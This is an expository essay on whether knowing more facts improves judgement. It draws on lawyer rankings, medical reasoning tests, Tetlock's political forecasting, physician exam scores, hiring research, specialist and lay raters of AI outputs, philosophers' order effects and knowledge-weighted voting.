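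Comparing versions worked much better than using the rubric. When the researchers combined the lawyers' verdicts on each task, the ranking from the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the ranking from the rubric scores. Comparisons also took less than half the time.

Individual lawyers were much less reliable than the combined ranking. They chose the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time and agreed with the majority of their colleagues 66.2% of the time. Length seems to have influenced them heavily. The versions meant to be better were usually longer, and a follow-up experiment that reversed the lengths suggested that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Preferring longer documents isn't necessarily a bias, because a longer document may be better if it covers more.

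The rubric's poor results matter for choosing an AI judge, because even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly will judge quality badly if the rubric leaves out what makes one document better than another. This weakens the case for a cheap judge based on the last section's moral reasoning tests, where small models applied a detailed rubric about as well as large ones.

Two OpenAI models made the same comparisons as the lawyers. The rankings from GPT-5.4-mini had an average correlation of 0.611 with the lawyers' rankings, compared with 0.375 for the larger GPT-5.4. This difference could be chance, so it may not be another case of a smaller, less knowledgeable model judging better. Each task has only three versions to rank, so without ties its correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and an average over 30 tasks is typically off by about 0.1.

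### Medical judgement

Medical researchers have a test, the script concordance test, that separates judgement from recall better than most. The test taker reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then receives a new piece of information. For instance, a doctor might suspect a blood clot in the lung and then learn that the patient has just taken a long flight. The test taker rates how this changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, on a five-point scale from much less likely to much more likely. The score depends on how experienced clinicians answered, with partial credit for reasonable differences (*Medmarks*, 2026).

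In 2025, McCoy and colleagues built a set of 750 such questions for testing models, drawing on ten collections from several countries, according to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* Pittman reports in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* that the models did better than medical students but worse than residents (doctors training in a specialty) and fully qualified specialists. The study's abstract, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, notes that o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, although it did better on other medical benchmarks. A hospital that chose between them by those benchmarks would have picked the model that scored lower here.

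AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the models' poor results to overconfidence. If most clinicians say a finding makes a diagnosis slightly more likely, a model that answers "much more likely" gets the direction of the evidence right but still loses marks. This overconfidence could be a real fault in judgement, since an overconfident doctor may stop looking for other explanations. It could also partly reflect how a model uses a five-point scale, like the low scores of one model in the Korean study.

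OpenAI's o1 series, which includes o1-preview, did much better in a separate study of diagnosis. On 143 difficult published cases, it included the correct diagnosis in its list of possibilities 78.3% of the time, according to epocrates, a medical information service. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique by the physician allenlimd, reports that in a test on emergency patients it was right 67% of the time at the first assessment, compared with 50% to 55% for two specialists. The difference was no longer statistically significant by the time the patients were admitted and more information was available. The critique adds that five of the study's six experiments compared o1 with doctors who had worked on different cases and been marked by different people.

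Diagnosis resembles TasteVal more than TASTE, because later findings usually show who was right. In both medicine and AI research, models have done better relative to experts when scored against outcomes than when scored on agreement with a panel. The tasks also differ in many other ways, so we can't be sure that the scoring standard explains the difference.

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, found that the models they tested were good at naming the final diagnosis once they had all the data but struggled at the start of a case. This is compatible with the emergency results, since doctors also find it harder to diagnose a patient they know little about. Newer models generally did better, with overall scores rising from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4.

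A model's medical knowledge may also fail to help the person using it. In a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and newer models may be better at asking for details that people leave out.

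## Do people who know more facts make better predictions, decisions and ratings?

So far, experts have mostly served as the standard for AI judges. But developers also hire people as judges, so it matters whether knowing more makes a person judge better. Psychologists have studied this for decades, often by comparing people's predictions and decisions with what happened later.

### Political experts

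The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting predictions for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions. The subjects included the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war.

The typical expert had a doctorate and 12 years of experience, according to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among them by how likely each seemed. Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and discrimination. Good calibration means that events an expert calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Good discrimination means that an expert gives high probabilities to what happens and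 low ones to what doesn't.

The experts' forecasts were barely more accurate than giving every outcome the same probability. Simply predicting that the recent past would continue worked better, and statistical models did much better. Experts were no more accurate in their own field than outside it, and years of experience made no difference. But they easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, who did far worse than they would have by giving every outcome the same probability.

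Tetlock concluded that "we reach the point of diminishing marginal predictive returns for knowledge disconcertingly quickly", as Menand quotes him in *Everybody’s an Expert*. He saw no reason to think that distinguished political scientists read new situations better than journalists or attentive newspaper readers do. The undergraduates' results fit this view, since undergraduates presumably know less than attentive newspaper readers. But the undergraduates also differed from the experts in age and experience, so this is weak evidence about the effect of knowledge.

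How the experts used their knowledge mattered more. Tetlock called those who explained everything by one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who combined many ideas and doubted grand theories "foxes". The foxes were more accurate, though a fox and a hedgehog could get the same score on a quiz about politics. When an outcome surprised them, the foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, compared with 19% for the hedgehogs. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock said that hedgehogs' forecasts got worse the more they knew, because they used their knowledge selectively to justify extreme predictions.

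The study probably made expertise look less useful than it is. The economist Bryan Caplan points out in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock left out questions that experts would have considered dumb. Experts agree on those questions, and the public may be wrong about some of them. This matters for judging AI outputs because a chemist who checks an AI tutor's answers will mostly deal with settled chemistry. Tetlock's experts also had little reason to try hard. Tetlock and colleagues note that he had to promise them anonymity and that they had no public contest to win.

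### The Good Judgment tournaments

In 2011, the research arm of the US intelligence community started a forecasting tournament. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped run the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of the project's volunteers made about 199 events over two years. One question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. All the volunteers had a degree, and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training.

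The tournament measured accuracy by the Brier score. For each possible outcome, the scorer takes the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and adds up the results. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it happens:

Brier score = (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

If the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.75² + 0.75², or 1.125. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome, so lower is better. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event is 75% likely can expect an average score of 0.375 by reporting 75%, but 0.5 by reporting 100%.

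The volunteers averaged 0.30, compared with 0.53 for giving every outcome the same probability. Because the volunteers could choose their questions, Mellers and colleagues compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question. The table shows how various measures correlated with accuracy. A positive correlation means that people with higher values on a measure made better forecasts.

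| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| How often the person updated forecasts | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent before making a forecast | 0.30 |
| Fluid intelligence (visual pattern puzzles) | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge, second-year quiz | 0.20 |
| Political knowledge, first-year quiz | 0.18 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 |

The knowledge quizzes consisted of true-or-false statements, for example that Azerbaijan and Armenia had formally settled their border dispute. With a correlation of 0.20, the person with the better quiz score is the better forecaster in about 56% of random pairs, if scores follow the usual bell curve. (The text of the paper also gives a correlation of 0.59 between knowledge and accuracy, but according to its table of results, 0.59 is the correlation between the two quizzes.)

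The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger. Random error in a test weakens its correlations, multiplying them by the square root of the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that isn't due to random error. The quizzes had low reliabilities of 0.53 and 0.64, and correcting for this raises both correlations to about 0.25. The volunteers were also all unusually well informed, which probably weakened the correlations further.

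The quiz scores still predicted accuracy after Mellers and colleagues allowed for intelligence, open-mindedness, training and teamwork. The scores had almost no correlation with the pattern puzzles (0.05 and 0.08). People who knew more also updated their forecasts more often, which explains part of their advantage. Frequent updating helps partly because later forecasts can use later news. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at people's first forecasts, knowledge still predicted accuracy, but how often people updated no longer did.

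A short track record predicted forecasters' later accuracy much better than a quiz did. After the first 25 questions had closed, Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had attempted an average of about 15 questions each. On the remaining questions, the two groups' scores differed by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. By a rough calculation from the published correlations, the 100 people with the best quiz scores and the 100 with the worst would have differed by only about 0.2 standard deviations in forecasting.

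### Exam scores and patients' deaths

Medicine provides stronger evidence in favour of knowledge tests. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) followed 6,898 newly trained US doctors who cared for hospital patients. The study compared how well doctors' scores on the internal medicine certification exam and their supervisors' end-of-training ratings predicted patients' outcomes. The data covered 455,120 hospital stays by patients with a median age of 79.

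Patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter on the exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctor scored in the bottom quarter (95% interval: 3.1% to 13.0%). Since 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, that is roughly three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. Patients of the top-scoring doctors were also 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days of leaving. They were only 3.5% less likely to die within 30 days, and exam scores didn't predict 30-day readmissions or length of stay.

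The supervisors' ratings predicted none of these outcomes. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings were 2.7% more likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors with low ratings, but the interval runs from 5.2% less likely to 10.6% more likely. A modest benefit from having a highly rated doctor is therefore still possible.

The written exam probably predicted patients' survival better than ratings by supervisors who had watched the doctors work because of how it measures knowledge, rather than because knowledge matters more than the other skills supervisors rate. The supervisors also rated medical knowledge separately, and that rating didn't predict the outcomes either. Exam scores are comparable between doctors, whereas each supervisor sees only some trainees and may be strict or lenient, or mistake confidence for competence. In ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors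 are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), Gray also blames the subjectivity of the ratings.

A precise measure of something related to competence can predict outcomes better than an imprecise measure of competence itself. Suppose competence correlates with good outcomes at 0.5 and knowledge at only 0.3. If a competence rating has a reliability of 0.25, its correlation with outcomes falls to 0.5 × √0.25, or 0.25. A knowledge exam with a reliability of 0.9 correlates at 0.3 × √0.9, or about 0.28, so it is the better predictor. For the same reason, a developer who replaces a knowledge benchmark with colleagues' impressions of which model "judges well" may end up with a worse judge.

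The study compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for differences between patients, but it didn't assign patients to doctors at random. Gray works for the American Board of Internal Medicine, which owns the exam. If the exam describes patients and asks what to do next, as many medical exams do, it also tests reasoning. The study didn't compare the exam with a direct test of clinical judgement, such as the script concordance test.

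Almanac, a publication on doctors' continuing education, summarises a later study with a similar result. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter on a continuing test of knowledge were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter.

Supervisors' ratings do predict some outcomes. In *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, trainees with better ratings for professionalism and communication later got better reviews from their own patients. Perhaps supervisors and patients notice much the same behaviour, while a missed diagnosis is harder to see.

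### Hiring

Like developers, employers have to choose people before seeing their work. Psychologists judge each selection method by its predictive validity, which is how well a test score forecasts performance on something else. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents estimates that the team first published in 2022, based on decades of studies. The last column of the table gives the correlation that a method should exceed in about nine out of ten settings.

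| Selection method | Average correlation with job performance | Exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Situational judgement test, "what should you do?" | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Situational judgement test, "what would you do?" | 0.26 | 0.11 |
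| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Job-knowledge tests predict job performance better than situational judgement tests, which seem to test judgement more directly. A situational judgement test describes a problem at work, such as a quarrel between two colleagues before a deadline, and offers several responses. In a random pair of employees, the one with the higher job-knowledge score performs better at work about 63% of the time, compared with 58% for the one with the higher situational judgement score.

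The two figures don't show that knowledge is more important than judgement, because they come from different studies of different jobs. Job-knowledge tests are mainly useful for hiring people who already have relevant experience. A situational judgement test may be a poor measure of judgement, because an applicant can recognise the best response on paper but still be unlikely to choose it at work. Many of the studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings, which in medicine failed to predict whether patients survived. About 80% of studies in this field test people who already have the job, so they don't directly show how well a test predicts later performance.

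The figure of 0.40 is for tests of knowledge about the job in question, and tests of less relevant knowledge predict performance markedly less well. Sackett and colleagues note that the best methods are generally specific to the job, while general tests of ability or personality do less well. They have since lowered their estimate for general mental ability from 0.31 to 0.23. On this evidence, a test of the chemistry that students ask about should better predict who can check a chemistry tutor's answers than a broad science benchmark would. It is less clear whether a trial batch of checking would do even better, because work samples predict performance slightly less well on average than job-knowledge tests.

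### Specialists and lay people rating AI outputs

Specialists and lay people can reach opposite verdicts on the same AI output. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other readers with a college education compared passages by skilled human writers and by AI. When the AI had only a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the other readers thought the AI's was better. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that experts chose the human passage for its quality 82.7% of the time, 38.7 percentage points more often than lay readers.

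The gap almost disappeared when the AI was trained further on a particular author's books. Experts then chose the human passage only about 38% of the time and lay readers about 31%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* suggests that the training removed clichés and awkward phrases that experts had used to recognise the AI's work. The experts may have marked the earlier passages down because the writing was worse, or because they could tell that a machine had written them. No later outcome can show which group was right about quality, and a publisher of popular novels might reasonably care more about what lay readers prefer.

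Specialists also agree with each other more than lay people do, at least on some tasks. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) asked people to rate AI replies to users who wanted emotional support. Two experts agreed with a kappa of 0.80 on how soothing the replies were and 0.69 on how well they reframed the problem. For pairs of lay raters, a similar measure of agreement was 0.27 and 0.26. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers agreed with experts at a median kappa of 0.33 and tended to see more empathy than the experts did.

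Some of this difference probably comes from shared definitions. As *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* points out, the crowd workers had no training in the theories of empathic communication behind the ratings. Experts who have learned the same definition of a good reply will tend to agree even if the definition is wrong. A short course in the definitions might bring lay raters closer to the experts without teaching them much psychology.

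Lay raters can also do badly on tasks that need no specialist knowledge. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared ratings of news summaries, including whether each summary was consistent with its article, which anyone can check by reading both. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the crowd's agreement with experts on consistency was −0.35, while the AI judge Gemma 3 reached 0.65. The crowd workers may have read less carefully than the experts or misunderstood the question. Few of the summaries contradicted their articles, so small differences in how people used the scale could also have had a large effect on alpha.

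### Fluent wrong answers

Lay people often fail to notice when an AI's medical advice is wrong. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. Participants in *But it sounded confident* largely agreed about accurate advice but were divided about inaccurate advice, which many accepted in some scenarios. Neither result shows how specialists would have done, and few studies seem to test specialists and lay people on the same fluent wrong answers.

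In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared ChatGPT's answers to 70 real questions about drug treatment with physicians' answers. All three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time, so even the beginner could tell which was better. They agreed much less about errors. The expert found false statements in 56% of ChatGPT's answers, the beginner in 46% and the advanced evaluator in 33%. Because there was only one person at each level, these differences may reflect how strict each person was, and there was no answer key to show who was right.

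*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that provides better evidence. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms the radiologists classified correctly.

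| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, though even they got more than half of the cases wrong. A test in which the AI is nearly always right would hide most of the value of experience. The experiment measured experience rather than knowledge, and it used brief suggestions rather than fluent explanations, which might be more persuasive. Still, the results fit the idea that expertise mainly helps people catch errors, as knowledge seemed to do for AI judges. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, also reports that non-specialists and junior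 trainees are more likely to accept incorrect AI outputs.

### When specialists disagree

A specialist's verdict can also depend on the information they are given. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) studied physicians who graded AI answers to health questions. Which physician did the grading accounted for only 2.4% of the variation, and no two specialties differed significantly in how much their members disagreed, so choosing better-qualified physicians would probably have done little to reduce the disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real uncertainty in the medical evidence had no effect. Clearer cases would have helped only a little, because missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of it remained unexplained.

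One response is to have experts agree on written standards first. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI does this. Senior practitioners evaluate the same AI outputs in interviews and explain their reasoning, which the company turns into rules. Other experts then use the rules to label a set of outputs, and engineers adjust an AI judge until it reproduces the labels. Forum AI chooses experts for how they reason as well as what they know, so candidates first work through practice cases, some of which already have scores.

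Forum AI has tried this on AI answers about the news. The rules sort each source an answer cites into one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flag outlets whose content a state controls. They also define when an answer is politically neutral. For instance, an answer that argues for one side counts as neutral if the user asked for that side's case.

| Judgement | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | AI judge against expert labels (F1) |
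|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State control | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutrality | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The company's minimum for agreement between experts is 0.67, so the rules for political lean fell just short.

Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to devise their own ways to rate sources without the experts' rules. A judge built with Claude Code that used the rules identified problem sources with a kappa of 0.79. Without the rules, Claude Code reached 0.03 and Codex 0.30. The two Claude judges presumably had much the same stored knowledge, so most of the gap between them must come from the rules. But the agents working without the rules had never seen an expert label or been told which kinds of source the experts counted as problems. They were partly guessing at the experts' definitions, much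 as a safety judge would if it had to guess a company's policy.

The comparison therefore shows that a judge needs to know the standard it is applying, but not that only experts could have written a good standard. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that non-specialists can't reliably judge an analysis of a geopolitical crisis, but they tested no lay raters, and a careful lay person with the written rules might sort newspapers from think tanks just as well. Even with the rules, the AI judge's sourcing scores for whole answers had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores.

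### Conditions under which knowledge pays off

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that expert intuition is reliable only when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice with feedback. James Shanteau had reached a similar view in 1992. He also argued that experts do best when they can break a problem into parts and check the result against a clear standard.

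Hospital medicine meets these conditions fairly well, because most of what a doctor learns about the body remains true for years and patients often get better or worse within days. Political forecasting meets them badly. A government may take years to fall, and the next crisis may not resemble the last. An expert who was wrong can also say that the prediction nearly came true, as many of Tetlock's experts did.

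Feedback alone doesn't make factual knowledge a strong predictor. The Good Judgment volunteers saw updated scores whenever a question closed, and some were consistently better than others, but knowledge still correlated only about 0.2 with accuracy. Practice may even make people's initial abilities matter less. The correlation between pattern puzzle scores and accuracy was 0.22 for the first 50 questions and 0.10 for the last 50. The volunteers lacked a stable subject, so a quiz on last year's politics would cover little of what decided the next year's events.

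These conditions come from comparing fields that differ in many other ways, so they are only a rough guide to choosing people to rate AI outputs. They suggest that a chemist should be worth paying to find errors in an AI chemistry tutor's answers, because the facts are stable and someone can check the chemist's verdicts. The same chemist may have no advantage in judging whether the tutor's tone will encourage a struggling student, and will rarely find out if they were right.

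## Does knowing more facts improve people's value judgements?

Unlike Tetlock's forecasting questions, the question of how much a town should value safe roads compared with fast ones can't be settled by events. Facts can still change what people think about such a question. Suppose a resident opposes a lower speed limit in her town because she thinks it would slow everyone down without saving any lives. She then learns that it would probably prevent two deaths a year and add three minutes to the average drive, and she changes her mind. She still wants the same things, but she has corrected a mistaken belief about what the limit would do.

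Her neighbour accepts both figures and still opposes the limit, because he thinks the lost time matters more. He may be wrong, but better traffic data won't show that he is. Knowing more facts should therefore improve people's value judgements when they are mistaken about consequences, but help much less when they agree on the consequences and weigh them differently.

### Are moral philosophers moral experts?

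Perhaps training in ethics helps people with the weighing. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that it does in his 1972 article "Moral Experts". He says that to reach a sound moral conclusion, a person has to gather information, decide which of it is relevant, combine it with a basic moral position and guard against bias. For example, people deciding whether it is wrong to eat meat have to consider that their desire to eat it may be influencing them. Singer thinks someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time to gather information and think, will get this right more often than other people.

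Much of that advantage has little to do with philosophy. A philosopher who spent a month reading traffic studies would probably judge the speed limit better than a busy resident, but so would an accountant who did the same. The relevant claim is that knowing moral concepts and arguments helps even when two people have the same facts and time.

*Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (Archard, 2011) argues against Singer's conclusion, but rejects several common reasons for doubting it, including the extreme disagreement among moral philosophers. Archard's own reason is that modern philosophers ultimately base their theories on common-sense morality, the basic rules that ordinary people already know and live by. Most philosophers would give up a theory that implied cruelty to children was fine. Archard concedes that philosophers may be the only people who can develop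 these rules into a full set of moral judgements, but he argues that they shouldn't want others to defer to them, because people should make up their own minds and govern themselves democratically.

The argument from common sense is hasty. Arithmetic builds on counting, which nearly everyone can do, but accountants still make fewer mistakes in long calculations. Gordon (2014) also rejects the argument in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!* In a survey excerpted by Ethical Psychology, the vast majority of philosophers said that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training contributes to it, though they have an obvious interest in the answer.

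Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, defends a more modest role for philosophers. They can help people make more informed choices, but people may still disagree about how much weight to give a view's drawbacks and benefits. For instance, a philosopher could point out to the neighbour that his reasoning would also count against seat-belt laws. The neighbour would then know more about what his position commits him to, but he might still hold it.

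### Order effects in philosophers' verdicts

Researchers have no answer key for testing moral expertise, but they can check whether something irrelevant changes people's verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, did this by changing the order in which professional philosophers, other academics and people outside academia read hypothetical cases.

One pair of cases came from the trolley problem, an ethics puzzle. In Switch, a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push one person into its path. Participants rated how good or bad each act was on a seven-point scale. The table shows the percentage who gave both acts the same rating.

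| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside academia | 53 | 68 |
| Academics in other fields | 55 | 71 |
| All philosophers | 54 | 73 |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50 | 75 |

The order in which people read about the two acts can't change whether they are equally bad, so some of these verdicts must be mistaken. Philosophers' verdicts were no more stable than other people's. The results were similar for cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits either a tree or a child, and for cases that compared causing harm with failing to prevent it.

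The order also seemed to affect the philosophers' principles. Participants later gave their view on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. People often use the doctrine to justify treating Push as worse than Switch. Among philosophers, 62% of those who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. Non-philosophers didn't show this shift. Training may have made the philosophers better at choosing principles that fitted their verdicts, even when the order of the cases had influenced those verdicts.

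Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, finds these results puzzling because most philosophers have known the trolley problem for years and should have reported the opinion they already held. Rini suggests that those who were swayed had no settled opinion. If so, the results are less worrying, because philosophers may be good at recognising which of their reactions are too unstable to build a theory on. Rini also notes that the order affected only 42% of philosophers' answers about the doctrine, and 34% of ethics specialists'. These figures are probably minimums, because each person saw only one order, so shifts in opposite directions would cancel out.

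Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested Rini's suggestion in a larger study in 2015, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. It included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Half of them had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were encouraged to think about other versions of the case. Neither these measures nor familiarity with the cases reduced the order effects. Philosophers who said they'd had a stable opinion beforehand were swayed by the order as much as the rest, though some may have been reluctant to admit that their professional opinions were unstable. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two acts equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second.

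Wording mattered even more than order. In one case, a disease threatens 800 people, and the choice is between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the options were worded as deaths, but 32% did when they were worded as lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

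However, the order of the cases no longer affected the philosophers' principles. 59% endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. The evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts on particular cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes their principles. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later experiments confirmed the order effects and that philosophers have at best a piecemeal advantage over lay people.

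These experiments test only part of what Singer claimed. The cases supply all the relevant facts, so participants couldn't do better by gathering information, and even those told to reflect typically spent less than two minutes on a case. The results are mainly evidence against the idea that training improves quick judgements when the facts are already given.

Stable verdicts can also be wrong. Someone who condemned every act would show no order effect. Philosophers' disagreements are in some ways stronger evidence of error than the order effects. In the 2012 study, the philosophers who read Switch first split 54% to 46% on whether the two acts were equally bad. If that question has a right answer, at least 46% of them got it wrong.

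### What would people want if they knew more?

Political scientists have tried to measure how much factual knowledge affects what people want. *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus, 1998) used US election surveys from 1988 and 1992 to estimate what the public would have wanted if everyone had been fully informed. These surveys record people's opinions, personal details such as income and education, and answers to factual questions about politics.

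The researcher first fits a statistical model of how opinions vary with quiz scores among people with similar personal details. The researcher then gives everyone a perfect score in the model, leaves their other details unchanged, and calculates how likely each person would be to support a policy. The average of these probabilities is the estimated support in a fully informed public. The information effect is the difference between this estimate and actual support.

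Suppose a survey asks about a welfare programme, and half of the public is poorer and half is richer. The table gives percentages.

| Group | Share with a perfect score | Support among people with a perfect score | Support among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 10 | 80 | 60 |
| Richer | 40 | 40 | 50 |

Actual support is 62% among poorer people and 46% among richer people, or 54% overall. If everyone had a perfect score and answered like the people in their group who already have one, support would be 80% among poorer people and 40% among richer people, or 60% overall. The information effect is the difference between the two overall figures, 6 points.

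That is close to the average in Althaus's later work. Actual and fully informed opinion differed by an average of 6.5 points across the survey questions in that work, according to Ahlstrom-Vij (2024) in *Political Knowledge*. The fully informed public was less conservative on social issues, the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on "morality issues" and the limits of government. Other researchers have applied the method to elections and found that full information would probably have changed the outcome of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones.

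"Fully informed" here means only that a person answers every quiz question correctly. Althaus notes in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* that the political theorist Jane Mansbridge used a much more demanding standard. She defined people's interests as what they would prefer with perfect information, including what they would learn by living through the results of each choice. A quiz can test only a small part of that information.

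The more serious objection is that quiz scores may reflect other differences between people. Ahlstrom-Vij estimates an information effect of 4.3 points on support for Remain in the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The model adjusts for gender, age, income, ethnicity and education, but not for which newspapers people read or who their friends are. If people who follow politics closely also tend to have pro-European friends, the friends' influence will be counted as an effect of knowledge. The quiz also dates from March 2019, almost three years after the vote. Some Remain voters may have started following politics because they lost, and learned the answers that way.

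Ahlstrom-Vij answers a related objection, that the quizzes ignore what people know from experience, such as what it is like to go hungry or face racism. Because the model keeps each person's income and ethnicity the same, it should preserve the knowledge that tends to come with them. This is only a partial answer, since two people with the same income and ethnicity can have had very different lives. It also doesn't deal with the effects of friends and newspapers. A better test would teach the facts to randomly chosen people and see whether their opinions change as the model predicts.

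The model also doesn't show whether people with high scores have more accurate beliefs about consequences or different aims. Like the speed limit's two opponents, they may disagree with others about what matters. It's hard to see, for example, why knowing more about how parliament works would make someone more conservative about morality.

Knowing more might even make some people's judgement worse. In a 2006 study that Ahlstrom-Vij discusses, Taber and Lodge argued that politically knowledgeable people are more prone to motivated reasoning because they can draw on more knowledge to argue against facts they dislike. Tetlock thought much the same about "hedgehogs", experts who interpret events through one big idea. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that some dogmatism is useful in politics because it protects people from lies and misinformation. But the same dogmatism would also make it harder for them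 to correct their mistakes.

### Votes weighted by knowledge

If political knowledge improves people's choices, perhaps people who know more should have more say. A system that gives them more power is called an epistocracy. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill proposed giving extra votes to the highly educated, and the philosopher Jason Brennan is the best-known defender of similar ideas today. He argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that it is presumably unjust to take away people's liberty or property, or seriously harm their prospects, through decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. A defendant could reasonably object to being convicted by jurors who had slept through the trial, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar complaint when ignorant voters choose their government.

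David Estlund, the philosopher who introduced the term, accepts that some people may know better than others how to govern, but he denies that this gives them a right to rule. A doctor may know which treatment a patient needs, but isn't entitled to force the patient to take it. Estlund also thinks that political power needs a justification all reasonable people could accept, and that reasonable people could reject any list of the wise.

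Brennan can agree that knowledge gives nobody a right to rule, because his principle is about who should not have power over others. But someone still has to make decisions once the incompetent have lost some of their power, and Estlund's objection applies again when the state has to justify its choice of those people.

Quiz scores also differ between social groups. Ahlstrom-Vij notes that people who are white, male, older or more educated tend to know more about politics, at least as the usual quizzes measure it. The demographic objection is that giving them more votes might be unfair in itself and might also lead to policies that harm everyone else. Estlund adds that the educated may share biases that nobody has yet identified, so adjusting for race, class and sex might not be enough.

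The welfare example shows how this could happen. The programme has 54% support and would have 60% if everyone were fully informed. But if only people with perfect scores could vote, richer voters would outnumber poorer ones four to one, and support would fall to 48%. The quiz would move the result away from what an informed public wants. The political scientists Sean Ingham and David Wiens argue more generally that any attribute could cause this problem if it is more common among people who pass the test and makes them less likely to vote correctly.

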